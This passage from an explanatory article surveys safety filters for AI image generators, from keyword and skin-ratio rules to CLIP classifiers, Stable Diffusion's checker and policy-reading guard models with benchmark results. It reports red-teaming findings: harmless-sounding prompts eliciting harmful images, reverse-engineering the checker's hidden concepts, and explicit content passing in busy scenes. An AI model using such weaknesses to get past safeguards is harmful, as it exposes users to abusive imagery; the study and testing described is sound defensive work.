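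The type of filter is unknown. The paragraph about Cheng mentions a charge of soliciting prostitutes, which he denies, so a list of sexual terms could have caused that refusal. The paragraph passed after Potash deleted the sentence mentioning the charge, but that sentence also described the detention. Moonshot's filter blocked one request ten times in a row after letting the identical request through twice. A plain word list would give the same result every time, though running different filters on different servers could also cause this inconsistency.

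It is also unclear whether these were errors. If the companies' policies forbid the subjects, the filters worked as intended, even if the results look like false positives to a reader of Wikipedia. The requests were for text, so the experiment doesn't show how either company filters image prompts.

### Harmless words, harmful picture

Even a perfect text classifier would judge only the prompt. The generator uses what it learned from its training images to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. OpenAI used the term "spurious content" for harmful images that nobody asked for, such as images of real guns in response to a request for toys.

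Adversarial Nibbler, the contest that supplied the pictures for DIVE, collected harmless-sounding prompts of this kind. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) report on its first round in *Adversarial Nibbler*. The round ran from July to October 2023 and used DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. In that round, 88 people submitted about 1,500 prompt-image pairs. Five trained raters then judged each prompt and each image, and a set of text classifiers scored the prompts.

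| Who considered the prompt unsafe | Prompts | Share that gave an unsafe image |
|---|---|---|
| Neither raters nor classifiers | 657 | 64.1% |
| Classifiers only | 132 | 37.1% |
| Raters only | 504 | 86.7% |
| Both | 227 | 73.1% |

These percentages imply about 1,073 unsafe images. The classifiers flagged the prompts behind 20% of them, and the raters flagged those behind 56%. So a text classifier as good as the raters would have caught far more unsafe images than the classifiers tested. But 39% of the unsafe images came from prompts that neither the raters nor the classifiers considered unsafe. The raters judged each prompt together with its image, and a gory picture may have made some prompts look worse. If so, people who read only the prompts would have missed even more unsafe images.

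A prompt filter would also have blocked some safe images unnecessarily, since about 61 of the 227 prompts that both considered unsafe produced a safe image.

These data don't show how often ordinary prompts produce harmful images, because participants tried roughly 12,000 different prompts and submitted only those that had produced one. One participant contributed more than a third of the entries. Later rounds brought the total to 6,105 prompts, 3,748 of them unique, according to *From Seed to Harvest* (2025). Sexual content was about eight times as common as hate, so the collection mostly shows one kind of failure.

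The generators from 2023 are out of date, but a prompt that looks harmless can still produce a harmful image. In OpenAI's 2026 test of Images 2.0, the check on the finished image caught 129 violations that the prompt check had missed, though the prompt check may simply have misclassified some harmful prompts.

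## Checking the image with fixed rules and fixed-category classifiers

A filter that checks the finished picture works from pixel values rather than words. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels reaches the filter as 786,432 numbers, three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. The simplest filters decide by applying a rule about colour to those numbers.

### Counting skin-coloured pixels

A skin-area rule looks for nudity by measuring how much of a picture is skin. It counts a pixel as skin if the colour falls within a set range, for example if the pixel has more red than green, more green than blue, and isn't too dark. Then it divides:

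skin ratio = skin-coloured pixels / all pixels

If the ratio is above a limit, such as 30%, the filter blocks the picture. The rule is quick and needs no training examples, and anyone can read it. The ratios in the table are invented, but they show how the rule goes wrong on a service that bans nudity.

| Picture | Skin ratio | Decision at 30% | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up portrait | 45% | block | allow |
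| Swimmers on a sandy beach | 60%, half of it sand | block | allow |
| Nude figure in a wide landscape | 4% | allow | block |
| Nude figure under blue stage lights | 2% | allow | block |

No other limit would work either, because the two harmless pictures have higher ratios than the two nudes. Swimwear is hard to distinguish from nudity even when the poses are identical, because a bikini covers so little of the frame. A swimmer might have a ratio of 34% and the same person naked 37%. A limit of 35% would separate those two pictures, but it would block the swimmer if she stood a step closer to the camera.

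The skin-colour rule fails under some lighting because a pixel's colour depends on the light as well as the surface. Blue light shifts skin outside the rule's colour range, and sunset light can make a white wall fall within it.

The range also has to cover every skin colour. If a developer sets it using pictures of light-skinned people, the filter will miss nude pictures of many dark-skinned people and wrongly block pictures of light-skinned people at the beach. Widening the range to include darker browns also brings in wood, leather and soil. Users can also ask an image generator for a pencil drawing or a green-skinned alien, which a range of human skin colours would miss.

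### Matching images that people already know

Another kind of rule compares a picture with a list of pictures that people have already judged. The list contains fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the pixels, so it doesn't need to contain the pictures themselves, which may be illegal to keep.

One simple method shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 grey squares, then writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the rest, giving a string of 64 digits. Resizing the picture or saving it at lower quality changes few of these digits, so the filter counts how many differ from a known picture's string and treats the new picture as a copy if, say, no more than five do.

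Accidental matches are rare. There are 8,303,633 ways for up to five of 64 digits to differ. If the digits of two unrelated pictures were independent coin flips, the chance of a match would be

8,303,633 / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹³

or less than one in a trillion. Real pictures are less random than coin flips, because many have a bright sky at the top or a face in the middle, so accidents happen more often than this. Longer fingerprints make them rarer.

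The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, keeps a list of their fingerprints. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, AI-generated images realistic enough to pass for photographs go on the same list as photographs, because UK law treats the two alike. Of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, 4,586 (about 1%) were AI-generated.

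Matching fails on a newly generated image because it isn't on any list yet. Generators normally start from random noise, so the same prompt entered twice gives two different pictures. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* warns that people can produce new abuse images within seconds. Once someone has found and listed such an image, fingerprints can stop copies from spreading, but they couldn't have stopped the generator from making it.

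An image service can still use fingerprints to check photographs that users upload for editing, and developers can use them to check training data. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, examined a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity filters. Its report *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* states that image matching and manual review found nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected to be abusive material of minors. The centre didn't search for abuse images new to it, so the true number may be higher.

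### Training a network from scratch

That collection belongs to *NudeNet*, a free nudity filter from notAI-tech. The filter's classifier estimates the probability that the whole picture is sexually explicit, and its detector draws boxes around body parts and labels them.

The classifier is a convolutional network. Its first layer slides small grids of weights across the pixels, and each grid gives a high output wherever the pixels match a particular pattern, such as an edge between light and dark. The next layer does the same with those outputs and responds to curves and textures. Later layers respond to larger combinations, such as the shape of a torso, and the last one produces the probability. Training sets the weights, as in a text classifier. Of the five older classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested, NudeNet was the only one not built on an existing model.

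Such a network doesn't need a hand-written rule for which colours count as skin. It can learn to recognise a navel under blue light if enough of the training images have blue lighting.

The detector has 16 labels, which include faces, feet and armpits as well as exposed genitals. A service can therefore write its own rule, such as "block exposed genitals and allow everything else", and change it without retraining the detector. But the service can't ban anything that has no label, and some labels depend on judgements it can't change. For example, the label for a covered belly is meant for bellies that are "Provocative, but covered", so labelling the training images required deciding which bellies were provocative.

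For the detector's first version, people labelled 12,000 images. For the second, software labelled all 160,000, partly using heat maps that mark the areas of a picture that most influenced a classifier's decision. Any mistakes that the software made became training examples for the detector. (Qu and colleagues give 160,000 as the number of images behind the classifier, but notAI-tech gives it for the detector.)

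### Building on CLIP

Developers need far fewer labelled images if they start from CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on about 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP has one part for images and one for text, and training moved each image's embedding towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Its embeddings therefore separate different kinds of scene, such as beaches and operating theatres, before anyone labels any harmful images.

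One way to use CLIP is to leave it unchanged and train a small classifier on its embeddings. *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes one such classifier from LAION, a non-profit that publishes large image datasets. ("NSFW" stands for "not safe for work" and here mostly means sexual.) The detector takes the 768 numbers of an image's embedding and produces a score from 0 to 1. NVIDIA distributes a version whose layers turn the 768 numbers into 64, then 512, then 256 and finally one. This version has about 214,000 weights, while CLIP has hundreds of millions. People labelled the test images but didn't check all the training labels.

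MultiHeaded, another classifier that Qu and colleagues tested, attaches five linear classifiers to the same CLIP embedding, one each for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Each multiplies the numbers in the embedding by its own weights and adds up the results, much as the simplest text classifier adds up the weights of words. Its developers trained it on only 800 images, all AI-generated. The classifiers receive only the embedding, not the image itself, so if CLIP gives a hate symbol and a harmless logo almost the same embedding, more labelled examples won't help much.

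Q16 compares the image with two pieces of text. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

This gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3).

The two texts start as ordinary sentences, such as "This image is positive" and "This image is negative". Training then adjusts their embeddings until harmful images lie closer to the negative one and harmless images closer to the positive one. The adjusted embeddings no longer correspond to particular words, so nobody can read Q16's rule the way one can read a keyword list.

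Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, took their examples from a database of 2,941 images that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. They used the 962 images with low average ratings as harmful examples and the 712 with high ones as harmless examples, leaving out the 1,267 in the middle. The 96.3% accuracy they report for their best version therefore applies only to images that people rated clearly one way or the other, while a real service also receives images from the middle.

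The low-rated images show things like harm, discrimination and exploitation, and Q16 isn't designed to detect ordinary nudity. Researchers therefore often combine it with NudeNet and count an image as unsafe if either flags it.

Schramowski and colleagues built Q16 to help people document datasets. It is named after the sixteenth question on a standard form, which asks whether a dataset contains anything that might offend or cause anxiety. They designed Q16 to flag too much rather than too little, and it flagged about 40,000 of the 1.2 million images in ImageNet, a widely used collection. A second model then wrote captions for the flagged images so that people could check them, a step that is missing when a service blocks whatever Q16 flags.

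### Stable Diffusion's 17 concepts

In 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. Like Q16, its safety checker compares images with text, but it uses ordinary words and phrases instead of trained embeddings. The developers published the checker's code but stored these concepts only as embeddings, which they said would limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out what the concepts were in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

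For every finished image, the checker computes a CLIP embedding and compares it with 17 stored concepts. In Hugging Face's *safety_checker.py* (2023), a version of the code from a company that hosts open models, each concept gets a score:

score = cos(image, concept) − threshold of the concept + a

If any of the 17 scores is above zero, the checker replaces the picture with a black one. Normally a is 0, but before computing the scores, the checker compares the image with three further concepts that describe children, such as "young child". If the image exceeds the threshold for any of these, a becomes 0.01, which has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01.

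Suppose someone generates a picture of a man in swimming trunks beside a pool, and then one of the same man with his small son. The thresholds in the table are real, but the similarities are invented and, for simplicity, the same for both pictures.

| Concept | Threshold | Similarity | Score without the child | Score with the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sexual" | 0.18 | 0.175 | −0.005 | 0.005 |
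| "nude" | 0.19 | 0.182 | −0.008 | 0.002 |
| "sex" | 0.21 | 0.160 | −0.050 | −0.040 |

The checker allows the picture of the man alone and blocks the one with his son. An adjustment of 0.01 matters because all 17 thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22. The family loses a harmless picture, but many services would accept that loss to catch more sexual images of children.

A comment in the code explains that developers can raise the starting value of *a* to make the filter stricter, but that this also blocks more harmless images. Boykis (2022) took this as a sign that content safety was still "a very human-judgment driven task", despite the deep learning around it. Someone seems to have chosen the thresholds by judgement too. Rando and colleagues found no documentation for the filter, and the later model card, Ozoani's *stable diffusion safety checker*, still has "More information needed" under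 many of its headings.

Rando and colleagues guessed that the concepts were short English phrases. They ran a long list of common words, swear words and names of body parts through the same version of CLIP and looked for embeddings identical to the stored ones. They found 15 of the 17 concepts and two of the three about children. They later learned of a list in one of LAION's repositories, which confirmed their results and supplied the remaining three.

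All 17 concepts were sexual. The checker had no concept for violence or gore, so it was not designed to block the wounded knight or a close-up of a severed limb. Detecting a child only lowered the thresholds for the sexual concepts, so it didn't help the checker catch violence. A filter for sexual images can be useful on its own, but the name "safety checker" suggests something broader. Because the concepts were hidden, a developer who put Stable Diffusion into an app could not easily find out that the app needed another filter for gore.

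The checker also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and it blocked 8 out of 15. When they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. All the blocked examples they show exceeded the threshold for the concept "nsfw". The researchers attribute this to unexpected associations in CLIP, which learned from captions on the web, where a famous name can appear alongside many kinds of content. Fifteen pictures are too few to estimate a rate, but the difference from the other names is unlikely to be due to chance. Rando and colleagues also show abstract images that the checker matched to both "nude" and one of the concepts about children.

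In a larger test, described in *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, Stöckl (2022) generated ten images from each of 26,204 WordNet noun definitions. The checker blocked 4,620 of the 262,040 images, or 1.76%. Some of the nouns were sexual terms, and the checker correctly blocked some of those images, so this isn't a false positive rate. But it also blocked images for "system clock", a part of a computer, and let through some explicit images for a sexual term.

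### One embedding for a busy scene

The checker can also miss sexual content that makes up only part of a picture. It compares each concept with a single embedding of the entire image, and a word like "nude" is a poor description of a crowded street with one naked person in it.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that a nude figure on its own has a similarity of 0.28 to "nude", that an ordinary street has a similarity of 0.10, and that CLIP roughly averages the two according to how much of the scene each takes up. (CLIP doesn't literally do this.) If the figure accounts for a share w of the scene, then

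similarity ≈ 0.28w + 0.10(1 − w)

With w = 1, the similarity is 0.28, above the threshold of 0.19. With w = 0.2, it is 0.136, so the checker allows the picture. In this example, the checker blocks the picture only if the figure accounts for more than half of the scene.

If a policy bans nudity, one naked person in an image is enough to break it, no matter how many clothed people the image also shows. But Rando and colleagues found that explicit images often got past the checker when the scene contained a lot of unrelated detail.

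One proposal is to cut the image into its components and check each one separately. NudeNet's detector does something similar by giving each body part its own box and score. Hive's commercial classifier applies the same principle to collages. According to its documentation, *Visual Moderation*, a collage gets the label of the most explicit picture it contains.

Checking the parts separately creates more opportunities for a false positive. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and a service cuts each image into nine, it will wrongly block

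1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 8.6%

of harmless images, assuming that the errors are independent. They usually won't be, so the real figure would be lower, but it would probably still be well above 1%. A piece also lacks the rest of the scene. A crop that shows only a bare chest might come from a sexual picture or from one of a doctor with a stethoscope. Another of Rando and colleagues' suggestions is to retrain CLIP so that explicit content counts for more in the embedding, which would keep the whole scene in view.

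### What these classifiers do in 2026

LAION's detector is still used to clean datasets. NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter* documents it as part of Curator, the company's software for preparing training data. By default, Curator removes images that score above 0.5, and NVIDIA advises users to look at a sample of the scores before choosing their own threshold.

A small classifier suits this job because the datasets are enormous. LAION-5B, for example, contains 5.85 billion captioned images. Qu and colleagues paid about $20 to have GPT-4V classify 1,000 images, and at that price classifying all of LAION-5B would have cost $117 million. Newer vision-language models may be much cheaper, but a classifier with 214,000 weights costs almost nothing to run once the embeddings have been computed.

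NudeNet and Q16 are best known as measurement tools. Researchers who want to make a generator safer run it on a set of prompts and use the two classifiers to count the unsafe images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection looked at 50 academic projects connected with NudeNet and found that 29 relied on its classifier or model. When such a project reports that a new method halves the number of nude images, the count includes any NudeNet errors. Researchers have also used MultiHeaded for measurement, on a smaller scale, to estimate how many unsafe images large public datasets contain.

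Hugging Face's software doesn't include Stable Diffusion's checker with SDXL, a later version of the generator, according to a reply in *SDXL Safety Checker*, a thread on the company's forum. Developers who want it have to add it themselves. Researchers still use the checker for comparison, as Wang, Hu and colleagues did in 2025 when they tested CLUE.

Companies still build and sell fixed-category classifiers that check individual images. NVIDIA's Cosmos uses one on the frames of its generated videos. Hive offers broad classes for explicit and suggestive images, as well as narrower ones, and lets customers decide what to do with the results. Its explicit class also covers drawings and diagrams of sexual subject matter, so a service for nursing students might need an exception for anatomy.

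## Checking the image with a model that reads the policy

With a vision-language model, a company can write an exception into the policy instead of retraining a classifier. Suppose a nursing school's policy is "Block nudity, except in medical illustrations", and the finished picture is a labelled diagram of the pelvis. The model turns patches of the picture into embeddings, processes them together with the words of the policy, and answers in text. The service can require a fixed format, such as a decision, a category and a one-sentence reason, so a program can act on the decision and a moderator can read the rest.

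Training determines what a fixed-category classifier counts as nudity. A vision-language model also learns a concept of nudity during training, and the written policy often fails to override it where the two conflict.

### LlavaGuard

LlavaGuard (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, *LLAVAGUARD*, 2024) is an early filter of this kind, built from general vision-language models. Its default policy has nine categories, including hate, nudity, weapons or drugs, and disasters. Each category lists what images should not show and what they can show. A service operating where cannabis is legal can move a line from the first list to the second, or allow the whole category. LlavaGuard then rates the image safe or unsafe and returns a category and a reason.

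To teach the model to follow such changes, the researchers took images labelled unsafe, changed the policy to allow the category each one violated, and changed the label to safe. They also made examples in which the policy allowed up to three other categories, so the label stayed unsafe. Without these, the model could have learned to answer "safe" whenever the policy mentioned an exemption.

On 824 test cases, the larger LlavaGuard model had a recall of 91.4% and a precision of 88.0%. GPT-4o had a recall of 56.0%. LlavaGuard had an advantage because the test images came from the same collection as its training images and had the same kind of labels.

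Helff and colleagues also measured the share of changed-policy cases each model got right, and combined it with balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe images and its accuracy on unsafe ones. Their published scores imply that LlavaGuard got about 89% of the changed-policy cases right. ImageGuard, a competing filter, caught 83.3% of unsafe images but got only about 17% of the changed-policy cases right, so it mostly kept blocking images the new policy allowed.

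The combined score has a weakness. The correct answer to every changed-policy case is "safe", so a model that calls everything safe gets all of those cases right without using the policy. An older version of Meta's Llama Guard caught only 0.6% of the unsafe images, yet its combined score was 66.9%, well above ImageGuard's 27.0%.

LlavaGuard's reasons should also be read with some caution. The researchers had a model write the reasons for the training examples after giving it the correct rating, because reasons written without the rating often didn't reflect the policy. LlavaGuard therefore learned from justifications of ratings that were already fixed. A plausible reason can save a moderator time, but it isn't a record of how the model reached its decision. When people reviewed a sample of LlavaGuard's output, they agreed with 88% of the ratings and 81% of the reasons.

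### Policies that contradict common sense

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models follow policies unlike those in their training. Its test, SafeEditBench, contains about 60 pairs of images. In each pair, one image is unsafe by ordinary standards and the other is a copy in which an image editor has changed only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled every image under five policies, ranging from one that allows all the images to one that forbids even kissing.

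The table shows results for the most permissive policy, a fairly conventional one and the strictest. The first column gives accuracy because F1 is meaningless when no image is unsafe.

| Model | Everything allowed (accuracy) | Conventional policy (F1) | Strictest policy (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model | 47% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 45% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
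| Llama Guard | 100% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 44% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| SafeGuard-VL, trained on edited images | 54% | 0.73 | 0.66 |

*ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model for moderating images, trained partly on generated images meant to be difficult. The model flagged 55% of the images under a policy that allowed all of them. Some of those flags may be defensible, because the policy mentions a limit on incitement to violence even though every image is labelled "safe". Llama Guard's perfect score under the same policy is no better evidence that it follows the policy, because it caught nothing under the strictest policy and so was probably calling nearly everything safe.

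Piao and colleagues trained their own filter, SafeGuard-VL, by reinforcement learning, showing the model an image and a policy and rewarding it when its verdict matched the label. The version trained on LlavaGuard's data did slightly worse under all five policies than the general model it started from. Training on edited images brought it above the general model under three of the five.

They also trained models on a single policy and tested them on the others. After ordinary training on the most permissive policy, the model labeled everything safe and had an F1 of zero on the other four. Reinforcement learning reduced performance on the other policies less, partly because it changed the model less. It raised accuracy on the permissive policy only from 47% to 50%.

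Safety training can also make a model worse at following other instructions. Piao and colleagues showed QwenGuard, a model in the LlavaGuard family, a street scene and asked how many cars were approaching. They told it to reply with only the letter of a multiple-choice answer, but it produced a safety report.

### PolicyShiftBench

The largest of these tests is PolicyShiftBench, from July 2026. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, wrote 28 policies in seven categories: nudity, violence, regulated goods, brands and copyright, cultural and religious taboos, privacy, and text inside images. Each policy suits a particular setting, such as a school or a news archive. The three privacy policies show how much the correct decision can change:

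| Photograph | Social media | Street-view map | Bank's identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A selfie | allow | block | block |
| A passport | block | block | allow |
| An empty beach | allow | allow | block |

The bank's policy, in the last column, accepts only pictures of identity documents, so it blocks the beach image. No list of harmful things could produce that result, because the beach image isn't harmful.

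Each test case combines an image with seven policies, one per category, and the correct answer is "block" if the image violates any of them. The 2,000 cases use only 265 images, so each image appears about 7.5 times on average, with different policies. For 262 of the images, the correct answer is "allow" in some cases and "block" in others. Half the cases use 16 policies that the researchers' own filter, PolicyShiftGuard, was trained on, and the other half use 12 new ones.

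Song and colleagues report a Policy Shift Score alongside F1. They group the cases by image and category, and within each group they form every pair in which one policy allows the image and the other blocks it. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both cases correctly. For example, if two policies allow a photograph and a third blocks it, the group has two pairs. A model that answers correctly for the blocking policy and only one of the allowing policies scores 50% for that group. The final score is the average over all groups.

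| | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.196 | 1.6% | 0.28 s |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.361 | 4.5% | 0.13 s |
| SafeGuard-VL | 0.510 | 4.0% | 0.15 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general model | 0.610 | 2.4% | 0.23 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.578 | 45.5% | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.706 | 50.6% | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 0.769 | 72.1% | 0.16 s |
| People | 0.901 | not reported | not reported |

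Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but a Policy Shift Score near zero. Half of all cases should be blocked, so a filter that blocks everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. Such a filter has a Policy Shift Score of 0% because it is wrong about one case in every pair. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had nearly the same results on the half of the test with familiar policies, with an accuracy of 50.0%, an F1 of 0.659 and a Policy Shift Score of 2.0%.

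Tossing a coin for each case would give a Policy Shift Score of about 25%, since both guesses would be right a quarter of the time. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 scored far below that, which means they usually gave the same answer whichever policy applied. A company whose policy matched those answers could still find such a filter useful.

PolicyShiftGuard did much better because its training included pairs of this kind. Each pair had one image, a policy that blocked it and a policy that allowed it. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the researchers added

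penalty = max(0, m − (s₁ − s₂))

where s₁ is the model's score for "block" under the blocking policy, s₂ is the same score under the allowing policy, and m is the gap they want between the two. With m = 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.6, the penalty is 0.6, and it falls to zero once the gap reaches 1. Without this penalty, the F1 of the 7B model was 0.592 instead of 0.769.

### How far to trust the ranking

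PolicyShiftGuard's lead depends partly on the familiar policies. On the 12 new ones, its accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 78.3% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, although its Policy Shift Score was still higher. Its worst category there was privacy, where the only new policy is the bank's. PolicyShiftGuard-7B got 15.3% of those cases right, compared with 92.0% for Gemini and its own 90.6% on the two familiar privacy policies. It had probably learned to block identity documents and couldn't reverse that when a policy required them.

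The images also aren't a representative sample of what a service produces. Song and colleagues chose cases near the boundary between policies, where changing one policy changes the answer, so a filter with a low score might still do well on ordinary images. The 50–50 split between "allow" and "block" is also far from what a service would normally see.

The figures for people come from an internal review. Reviewers who couldn't see the labels agreed with them in 88% of cases with familiar policies and 90% of cases with new ones. When reviewers could see the labels, they judged 95% of them reasonable. So some of the 10% to 12% of disagreements probably come from faulty labels, and others from people misreading a long policy.

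Two of the six authors are affiliated with Virtue AI, a company that sells AI guardrails, and the team built the filter that ranked first. They have published the data and code, so others can check the results.

### Models describe the picture and rules decide

Nobody labelled the 2,000 cases directly. Song and colleagues instead had three vision-language models answer 53 yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it shows a readable number plate, real bloodshed or a regulated combat sport. They took the majority answer to each question, and a short program then applied the policies. The part of the social media policy that deals with real violence is

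block if real graphic violence AND NOT news or history AND NOT combat sport

A photograph of a boxer with a bleeding nose shows real violence and a combat sport, so this rule allows it. The school policy blocks real violence and combat sports, so it blocks the photograph given the same answers. The models would label a painting of a bleeding knight as fictional violence, which the social media policy allows and the school policy blocks.

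PolicyShiftBench uses this method only to produce its labels. PolicyShiftGuard reads the policies directly and answers in about five tokens (words or parts of words), giving only a decision and a category number. But a company could also use the method in a live filter, with a learned model identifying what is visible and explicit rules determining what to do about it. CLUE does something similar when it checks a rule's preconditions one at a time, and NudeNet's detector can be used this way for a fixed set of body parts. With a vision-language model, the company can add a question by writing a sentence.

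This makes mistakes much easier to trace. If the filter blocks the photograph of the boxer on the social media service, the log might show "real graphic violence: yes; combat sport: no". A moderator can see that the model missed the boxing ring and that the rule is fine. If the log shows "combat sport: yes" and the filter still blocked the photograph, the fault is in the rule. The company can measure errors on each question separately. It can also test a new rule on last month's stored answers without running the model again, as long as the rule needs no new questions.

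The models can still be wrong about what the picture shows. All three gave the same answer to 97.5% of the questions, but most of the questions are easy for most pictures, such as whether a landscape contains a credit card. The remaining 2.5% comes to more than one split vote per image on average. All three models can also make the same mistake, which a majority vote won't correct.

The effect of an "unknown" answer depends on the question. Song and colleagues' program treats it as "no", so it lets a picture through if the models can't tell whether it shows real violence, but blocks the boxer if they can't tell whether the picture shows a combat sport. The final data contained no unknown answers, but some would probably occur in a live filter.

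Some of the questions also look descriptive but require a judgement, such as whether an image is "sexually suggestive" or whether tissue is visually disturbing. A written rule was supposed to replace these vague terms, and they are still vague when used in a question.

The questions can also differ from the policy. The school policy blocks kitchen knives, but the corresponding question is about everyday tools "used offensively". A model that reads the policy might block a picture of a cookery lesson, while the labelling program would allow it and count the model's answer as an error. The program's answer is more sensible here, though a school that wanted no knives at all would disagree.

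Every question that can trigger a block adds some false alarms, just as checking an image piece by piece does. Exceptions in the rules would prevent some of these false alarms.

### Newer models on ordinary posts

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content*, tested two newer models than Song and colleagues did, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5. The models had to apply a policy of about 3,000 words to posts with text and images from the social network Bluesky. The posts came from people rather than an image generator.

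In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers judged 2.7% to be harmful. Gemini 3.5 had a recall of 67% and a precision of 55%, while GPT-5.6 had a recall of 58% and a precision of 31%. Bluesky's own moderation system had a recall of 12%, though everything it flagged was harmful. The sample contained only about 27 harmful posts, so one post changes recall by nearly four percentage points, and small differences in recall are weak evidence that one system is better than another.

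When given only short descriptions of the categories, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags. But when Majumdar and colleagues asked two open models to cite the rules behind their decisions, each left about half of the 177 rules uncited. When the two models disagreed, they often cited different rules, such as the definition of rudeness and an exception to it. Two of the researchers then judged which decision was better, and their agreement was only 0.27.

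Specialized safety models did worse than general ones here too. On the random posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, the general model it is based on, reached 0.44.

The same test included Shieldstral, a small filter that the French company Mistral released in July 2026. It takes an image and a question, such as whether the image contains violence, and returns a score between 0 and 1. With Bluesky's policy, it caught 96% of the harmful posts but flagged 34% of the whole sample, so only 7% of its flags were correct. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, report a much better average F1 of 0.838 on three image tests, but harmful images are far more common in such tests than in a random sample of posts. They tested how well Shieldstral adapts to new policies only on text, where its F1 was 0.913.

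NVIDIA's newest filter also accepts a company's own policy along with images and text. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) lists few false positives and fast answers among the filter's design aims. Calvi and colleagues found the filter less effective on images alone, which they attribute to its focus on conversations. Mistral's product competes with NVIDIA's, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

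### Speed and cost

Small policy-reading filters are fast enough to check an image before the user sees it. The smaller LlavaGuard model takes 0.075 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100 chip, and PolicyShiftGuard-7B takes 0.16 seconds per case. GPT-5.4 and Gemini run on their providers' servers, so their times aren't directly comparable.

Letting a model write out its reasoning before answering makes it much slower. In Song and colleagues' test, doing so raised one Qwen3.5 model's Policy Shift Score from 18.6% to 29.8%, but also raised the time per case from 0.12 to 13.1 seconds. PolicyShiftGuard scored worse when trained to reason before answering, with an F1 of 0.646 instead of 0.769.

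The large commercial models are also expensive at scale. Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 to run Gemini 3.5 on their 4,000 posts and up to $63 for GPT-5.6, or about 1.2 and 1.6 cents per post. At those prices, a service producing a million images a day would pay $12,000 to $16,000 to check them. That is not much less than the 2 cents per image that Qu and colleagues paid for GPT-4V. Longer policies cost more because the model has to process the text again for every image.

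A company can also give the model past decisions instead of rules, but this costs still more. With ten example posts for each category, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.59 on the random posts, almost the same as its 0.60 with the written policy. The cost was 2.7 times as high for Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as high for GPT-5.6.

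## Judging harms the image alone does not show

A model given the policy can block nudity and still allow medical illustrations, because a labelled diagram looks different from a photograph. It can't apply a rule that allows nude pictures only of adults who agreed to them, because a picture doesn't show whether they agreed. Other facts that decide whether a picture does harm are invisible too. Each row of the table describes a single image in two situations.

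| Fact outside the picture | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person exists and agreed | The nude woman in the picture doesn't exist | She is a real colleague who never agreed |
| Age | The model in the underwear advert is 19 | She is 17 |
| Whether the event happened | The mayor did take the envelope of cash | He never did |
| Caption | A pig, with the caption "Born this morning" | The pig, with a classmate's name as the caption |
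| Who receives it | A woman's partner, to whom she sent it | Her employer |

An image filter computes its score from the pixels, so identical images get identical scores. Suppose the same nude picture reaches the filter 100 times, and the woman in it agreed to 70 of these uses but not to the other 30. The filter can allow all 100 and miss 30 harmful uses, or block all 100, including 70 harmless ones. A bigger model or more training examples wouldn't reduce the errors below 30.

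Exact copies are rare among newly generated pictures, but the same limit holds whenever the missing fact, such as consent, leaves no trace in the pixels. Sometimes the setting gives a weak clue. If most of the non-consensual nudes in the training data show ordinary bedrooms and most of the consensual ones show studios, a classifier will learn to recognize bedrooms. It will then block pictures a couple made of themselves in their bedroom and pass a non-consensual fake that looks like a studio photo.

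### One picture, two captions

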